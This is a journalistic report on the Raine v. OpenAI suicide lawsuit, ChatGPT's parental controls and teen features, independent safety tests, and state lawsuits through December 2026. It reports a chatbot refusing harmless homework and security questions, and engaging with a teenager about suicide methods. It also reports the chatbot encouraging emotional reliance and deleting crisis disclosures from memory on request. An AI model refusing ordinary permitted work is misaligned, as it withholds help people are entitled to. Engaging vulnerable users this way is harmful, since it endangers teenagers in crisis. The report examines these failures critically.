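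Ryan McBain, the lead author of the RAND study, had no such role in the announcement. He told reporters that parental controls and the routing of sensitive conversations were encouraging but "incremental steps". He said independent safety benchmarks, clinical testing and enforceable standards were missing. Virginia Tech's *Experts say parental controls are good, but AI still needs more oversight* (2025) likewise reports that its specialists saw progress but thought it might not be enough to prevent harm.

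The dispute was more about the controls' purpose than their usefulness. Torney and McBain could welcome them as a first step, but the family's lawyers judged them as a response to a death. By that standard, a setting that parents might never find was bound to look inadequate.

### The amended complaint and OpenAI's answer

On 22 October 2025, the Raines filed an amended complaint making the more serious accusation that OpenAI had loosened its safeguards before Adam died. According to Futurism, the complaint cites at least two changes to OpenAI's Model Spec, in May 2024 and February 2025. The family alleges that the later change removed suicide and self-harm from a list of prohibited content about two months before Adam's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025).

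If the allegation is true, some of what OpenAI announced in September restored protections it had earlier removed. The allegation could also help the Raines' claim for punitive damages, which under California law require malice, oppression or fraud. Their original complaint already accused OpenAI of consciously disregarding the safety of minors, and a decision to relax a safety rule would support that accusation better than a failure to think of the rule in the first place.

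The February 2025 revision can't explain how ChatGPT began discussing suicide methods with Adam, though, because by the family's own account it was already doing so in January. The revision could only have made later conversations worse. The May 2024 change fits the family's argument better, since it came before he started using ChatGPT regularly. But the Raines would still need to show that the change affected the product, because a new version of the Model Spec does not alter a model until OpenAI trains or instructs it differently.

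OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November. *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology* (Booth, 2025) reports that the company denied ChatGPT caused Adam's death and attributed it to his "misuse" of the product. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI said that the chat history shows ChatGPT directing him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life.

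The figure of more than 100 referrals is evidence that ChatGPT didn't simply ignore the danger, but it doesn't contradict the family's main complaint. They accept that ChatGPT sometimes gave Adam a hotline number, and object that it then continued the conversation. They also count 377 flagged messages, so ChatGPT could have made more than 100 referrals and still given none in response to many dangerous messages. The full transcripts would show what ChatGPT wrote after each referral, which is more informative than either total.

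The argument about misuse depends partly on what OpenAI could have foreseen, since the Raines say that Adam used GPT-4o in a reasonably foreseeable way. The *New York Times* investigation supports them on this point. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the company's technology before ChatGPT existed and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance in response to questions about suicidal thoughts. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her account makes it difficult for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have expected a vulnerable person to use a chatbot in this way, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4o was defective, because she was testing a much older model.

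### Whether the new protections can count against OpenAI

California law limits how the Raines can use the September measures to argue that OpenAI could have protected Adam and didn't. Section 1151 of the state's Evidence Code bars evidence of safety measures taken after an event if a party offers it to prove negligence or other culpable conduct. The rule is meant to keep companies from fearing that fixing a problem will help someone sue them. The Raines may still be able to use such evidence for another purpose, such as showing that parental controls were feasible if OpenAI disputes it.

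In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a case about a vehicle's gearbox, the California Supreme Court held that section 1151 does not apply to strict liability claims. The court reasoned that a mass manufacturer would not risk more injuries and lawsuits by leaving a product unimproved just to keep evidence from one plaintiff. OpenAI released parental controls within five weeks of being sued, which fits that reasoning quite well.

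This makes the question of whether ChatGPT is a product more important to the family. If the court decides that it isn't, the Raines lose their strict liability claims and, with them, a way to present the new protections to a jury as evidence of a defect.

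## How the protections fared from October 2025 to December 2026

Outside groups began testing the parental controls within weeks of their release. The distress notifications had the most problems. In autumn 2025 they often arrived at least a day late, and in some tests a year later they never arrived.

### The first tests

Common Sense Media was among the first to criticize the controls, which its own Robbie Torney had called "a good starting point". On 23 October 2025, it credited OpenAI with "meaningful progress" but rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers (Common Sense Media, 2025). When its testers raised suicide or self-harm, the alert to the parent frequently took more than 24 hours to arrive. The group also found that ChatGPT's safeguards still weakened in long conversations, a problem OpenAI had admitted in August.

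Common Sense Media tested the alerts again in November. Torney later said in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that even after explicit messages about suicide and self-harm, alerts took from 24 hours to more than 48 hours to arrive, and some never came. A warning that arrives two days after a teenager describes a crisis could easily be too late. Human review may explain part of the delay, but only OpenAI could see how long each step took.

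Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin saw much faster alerts, which arrived after 4 and 12 minutes in two examples. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to write questions that a child might ask in seven areas of risk. People then put those questions to ChatGPT from a child's account while the team watched the linked parent's inbox. Two examples don't show that OpenAI had fixed the delays.

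The alerts were also inconsistent. Questions about physical harm, pornography and health sometimes triggered one, while questions about invading someone's privacy, fraud, hate speech and malware never did. OpenAI hadn't promised alerts for those last four topics, so their absence is hard to call a malfunction. The inconsistency on physical harm and health is more worrying, because a parent who gets no alert can't tell whether anything happened.

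Ersoz and colleagues also found that ChatGPT refused some harmless questions, including ones about anatomy homework and how to avoid being hacked, without telling the parent. But the model then in use gave fewer unsuitable answers than GPT-4o, which Adam Raine had used. The researchers acknowledged that real children may write quite differently from an AI model imitating them.

Zhu also found problems with age checks, delayed enforcement and exposure to risky content when using a simulated teenager's account for *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, a Family Online Safety Institute report.

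### How many families linked accounts

OpenAI had published no figure for this by August 2026, when Torney and Radesky listed it as an unanswered question in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. They also asked how long alerts take and how often the system fails to send one.

The share of teenagers with linked accounts limits how much good the alerts can do. If a tenth had linked accounts, and those at risk were no more likely than others to have one, even a perfect alert system would miss nine in ten of the teenagers who needed it. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that the overwhelming majority of parents don't use oversight tools, partly because companies make them hard to find. He was speaking generally and had no figures for ChatGPT. OpenAI would have had good reason to publicise high uptake, so the fact that it published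 no figure is some evidence that uptake was low.

### New rules and new alerts

In December 2025, OpenAI added a section on under-18s to its Model Spec. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union online safety programme, lists the four commitments behind it: put teenagers' safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encourage support from people offline, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and set clear expectations. The first commitment turned Altman's September promise into a rule for the model. Fox News reported that many experts were waiting to see how the new rules worked in practice.

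On 13 July 2026, OpenAI began alerting linked parents when it bans a teenager's account for violent activity. This alert is narrower than the self-harm alert, which doesn't depend on a ban.

The biggest change came on 18 August 2026 with ChatGPT for Teens, which is a set of features and restrictions within the ordinary app, not a separate app. Much of it concerns schoolwork. Study Mode guides pupils through a problem with questions and hints, and parents can set Study Hours, when new chats start in that mode.

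Two of the changes relate more directly to the Raine case. The distress notifications OpenAI promised for eating disorders started on 10 September, over three weeks after the announcement. OpenAI also tightened its under-18 rules to keep ChatGPT from speaking romantically to teenagers, fostering emotional reliance or suggesting that it is conscious or has feelings. These rules address the Raines' complaint about dependence far more directly than any setting a parent can switch on.

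Memory, however, stayed on by default. A lawyer for Fairplay called the lack of automatic limits on features like memory "a major gap in safety" (So, 2026, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*).

OpenAI's system cards also began to include tests of how its models respond to users under 18. The tests use difficult cases involving self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content and age-restricted goods. The launch post lists these areas but gives no scores. Even good scores would not show whether alerts reach parents, because the tests measure the model's replies.

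### Requests for evidence

Critics mostly welcomed OpenAI's commitments but wanted proof that it had kept them. Torney told Engadget that the launch made "some really important commitments" but that his group needed evidence they worked. Meetali Jain, director of Tech Justice Law, which represents the Raines and other families suing OpenAI, asked the company to explain how it would implement its safeguards and to accept independent testing. As long as companies police themselves, she said, "we will never be able to hold them to their word". Jain's organisation has an interest in the dispute, but Torney's, Common Sense Media, was not suing and wanted much the same thing.

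Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said that full-time employees review all flagged content before notifying a parent, and that the company aims to send the alert within an hour of the message that prompted it. The one-hour target was the only promise OpenAI made that outsiders could check, and it improved on the 2025 announcements, which gave no timeframe. Golin doubted that OpenAI had hired enough people, and asked how many chats they review each day and how long they spend on each.

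The case for the eating-disorder alerts was stronger. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who researches eating disorders at Washington University in St. Louis, supported them because one of the most effective treatments for adolescents relies on parents to help restore the child's weight. She acknowledged that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the problem. Golin thought OpenAI should have tried the alerts on a smaller group first to see whether they help teenagers.

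### The October 2026 assessment

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published the most thorough test on 7 October 2026. It had been testing ChatGPT's teenage accounts since July, so it could repeat the same prompts after the August launch. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts in all. The institute's report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

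To find out what triggers an alert, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers posed as four teenagers in crises involving suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. No parent received an alert, although the testers described the danger explicitly from the first few exchanges. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

OpenAI objected that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which it said takes about three hours. The institute found that some of its accounts had passed three hours and others had not, but it did not publish how many of each. The result is hard to interpret without those numbers, because it would be much stronger evidence that the alerts failed badly if ten accounts had passed three hours than if only two had. After reviewing the institute's draft, OpenAI added the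 three-hour wait to a help page. Until then, a parent who linked accounts because of a worry that evening could easily have thought the alerts were already working.

The institute did get four alerts from accounts it had used for weeks. Before the launch, testers sent 541 prompts that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to need a crisis resource, such as a hotline. Two alerts followed, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, 251 such prompts on a different account led to two alerts within the hour, one about self-harm and one about disordered eating. That is much faster than in 2025 and meets OpenAI's target, though two alerts are very little evidence.

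Neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and OpenAI sent no more while the testers kept raising the same subjects. A parent who had already spoken to their child might reasonably have thought the danger was over.

From this pattern, the institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a single message is. If so, the alerts might not help a teenager who has only used ChatGPT for homework when they first disclose a crisis. But an account with weeks of history has also had weeks to finish linking, so OpenAI's explanation fits most of the same results. Only results from the new accounts that had passed three hours can be used to distinguish the two explanations, which is another reason the missing number matters.

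### What ChatGPT told teenagers in a crisis

The institute also compared how ChatGPT answered 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource before and after the launch.

| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a hotline, a professional or another medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
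| Named a hotline when the subject was suicide or self-harm | 88% | 77% |

ChatGPT made 74% of the warranted referrals, which the institute accurately describes as missing more than one in four. Most of the replies that lacked a warranted referral probably still told the teenager to talk to an adult, since 94% of all replies did. The institute's clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT generally refused to give instructions for self-harm. The institute rated ChatGPT "Unacceptable" under a strict standard, which requires it to point to help in at least 95% of the cases that call for it. ChatGPT fell short on three of the five severe harms the institute tests for.

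The fall in hotline referrals for suicide and self-harm is hard to excuse in a product OpenAI presented as safer. ChatGPT also stopped asking most of the questions that help show how much danger someone is in. Almost every reply to these prompts contained a question before the launch, compared with 13% afterwards. But OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new teen features may not be responsible.

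*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reported OpenAI's reply that its own, larger data showed more hotline information reaching under-18s over the same period. Both could be true, because the total would rise if more teenagers raised these subjects, even if each became less likely to see a hotline number. OpenAI would need to publish the rate to settle the question.

The new limits on human-like behaviour had a mixed effect. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, as it had before the launch. But it still named a favourite colour and talked about its interests. When a tester said that friends were worried about how much the tester used it, the reply included "You don't have to stop talking to me", the same sentence it had written before the launch. After another tester described symptoms of psychosis and then said they were a joke, ChatGPT suggested speaking to an adult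 but also said it had removed the disclosures from its memory. If OpenAI relies on earlier warning signs to recognise a later crisis, deleting them on request would prevent it from doing so.

Testers also found easy ways around Quiet Hours and Study Hours. OpenAI told Axios that it deliberately lets teenagers leave Study Mode, a decision it made after consulting education experts and teenagers. That is reasonable for homework, but a parent who sets the hours may well expect them to be binding.

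The testers who registered as adults sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, and ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version. OpenAI replied that age prediction can take up to two weeks and deliberately relies on more than what users say about their age. The seven-day test therefore can't show that ChatGPT would never have moved them. But by OpenAI's account, a 13-year-old who registers as an adult may go two weeks without the full protections, even after giving their real age. OpenAI said such users get some added protection in the meantime.

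OpenAI said the assessment does not reflect how its safeguards work in practice. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) noted that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it reviews. If that funding influenced the assessment, it probably made the verdict more favorable.

The institute asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. But many teenagers would probably claim to be adults, and the institute's own tests suggest that OpenAI might not notice. Those teenagers would then lose the protections that do work.

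### How the protections became evidence against OpenAI

The Raines had faulted OpenAI for, among other things, offering no parental controls. OpenAI later added them, and in 2026 states began suing the company, partly over what it told parents about the controls.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that they had violated the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and caused a public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's parental controls page in its first numbered paragraph. It alleges that OpenAI assured families that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers while leaving account linking optional, sending alerts only in "limited situations" and giving parents no way to see what a child had told the chatbot.

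Those three points match OpenAI's own description of the controls. Florida's allegation that the free version has no gatekeeping or age verification "whatsoever" is weaker. OpenAI had begun rolling out age prediction in January, which Florida doesn't mention in its passage on age checks. The claim about verification may hold, because age prediction only estimates a user's age, but restricting suspected minors is a form of gatekeeping.

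Florida also retells Adam Raine's story in its complaint. His death may help show that ChatGPT was dangerous, but it can't show that the parental controls failed, because OpenAI released them more than five months after he died. Other people in the complaint, such as 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, were adults, whom the controls would never have covered. Tests of the controls are better evidence for a claim that OpenAI misled parents. The institute warned that ChatGPT for Teens could give parents "false confidence," which is close to what the states are trying to prove.

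On 14 October, a week after that warning, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also allege that some guardrails are easy to get around, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent or adequate steps to find out which users were children. OpenAI relies mainly on age prediction to identify children, so its accuracy could matter a good deal in these cases. Texas filed its own suit later in October.

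OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with them on policies for the whole industry. However, the institute found that some mental health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure. Those apps are far smaller than ChatGPT and serve a narrower purpose, so OpenAI may still lead among general chatbots, but parents might take "industry-leading" to mean that it leads those apps too.

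In the Raine case, OpenAI may try to keep the jury from treating its later safety measures as proof of earlier negligence. That argument is little use against a state that is suing over how OpenAI advertised those measures. Companies may respond to such suits by promising less, or by adding protections without telling parents about them. OpenAI could avoid most of this problem by publishing how often its alerts fail.

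### Where the Raine case stands

In early 2026, California's courts brought the Raine case and similar suits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding, No. 5431. This puts the cases before a single judge, who can decide shared questions once, such as whether ChatGPT counts as a product, so that several judges don't reach different answers. The families' claims remain separate, and each family must still prove that ChatGPT contributed to its own loss.

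Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the families in August 2026. Tech Justice Law filed four new complaints on 14 October and expects them to join the proceeding. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). Bernard and Hendrix counted a dozen earlier complaints by the organisation and its partners, many of them already in the proceeding.

A larger group of families can share the cost of experts and of obtaining OpenAI's internal records. The Raines need those records to show what the company knew about Adam's flagged messages. But they may wait longer for their own trial as part of a group. At the start of December 2026, more than 15 months after they sued, no jury had heard their claims.
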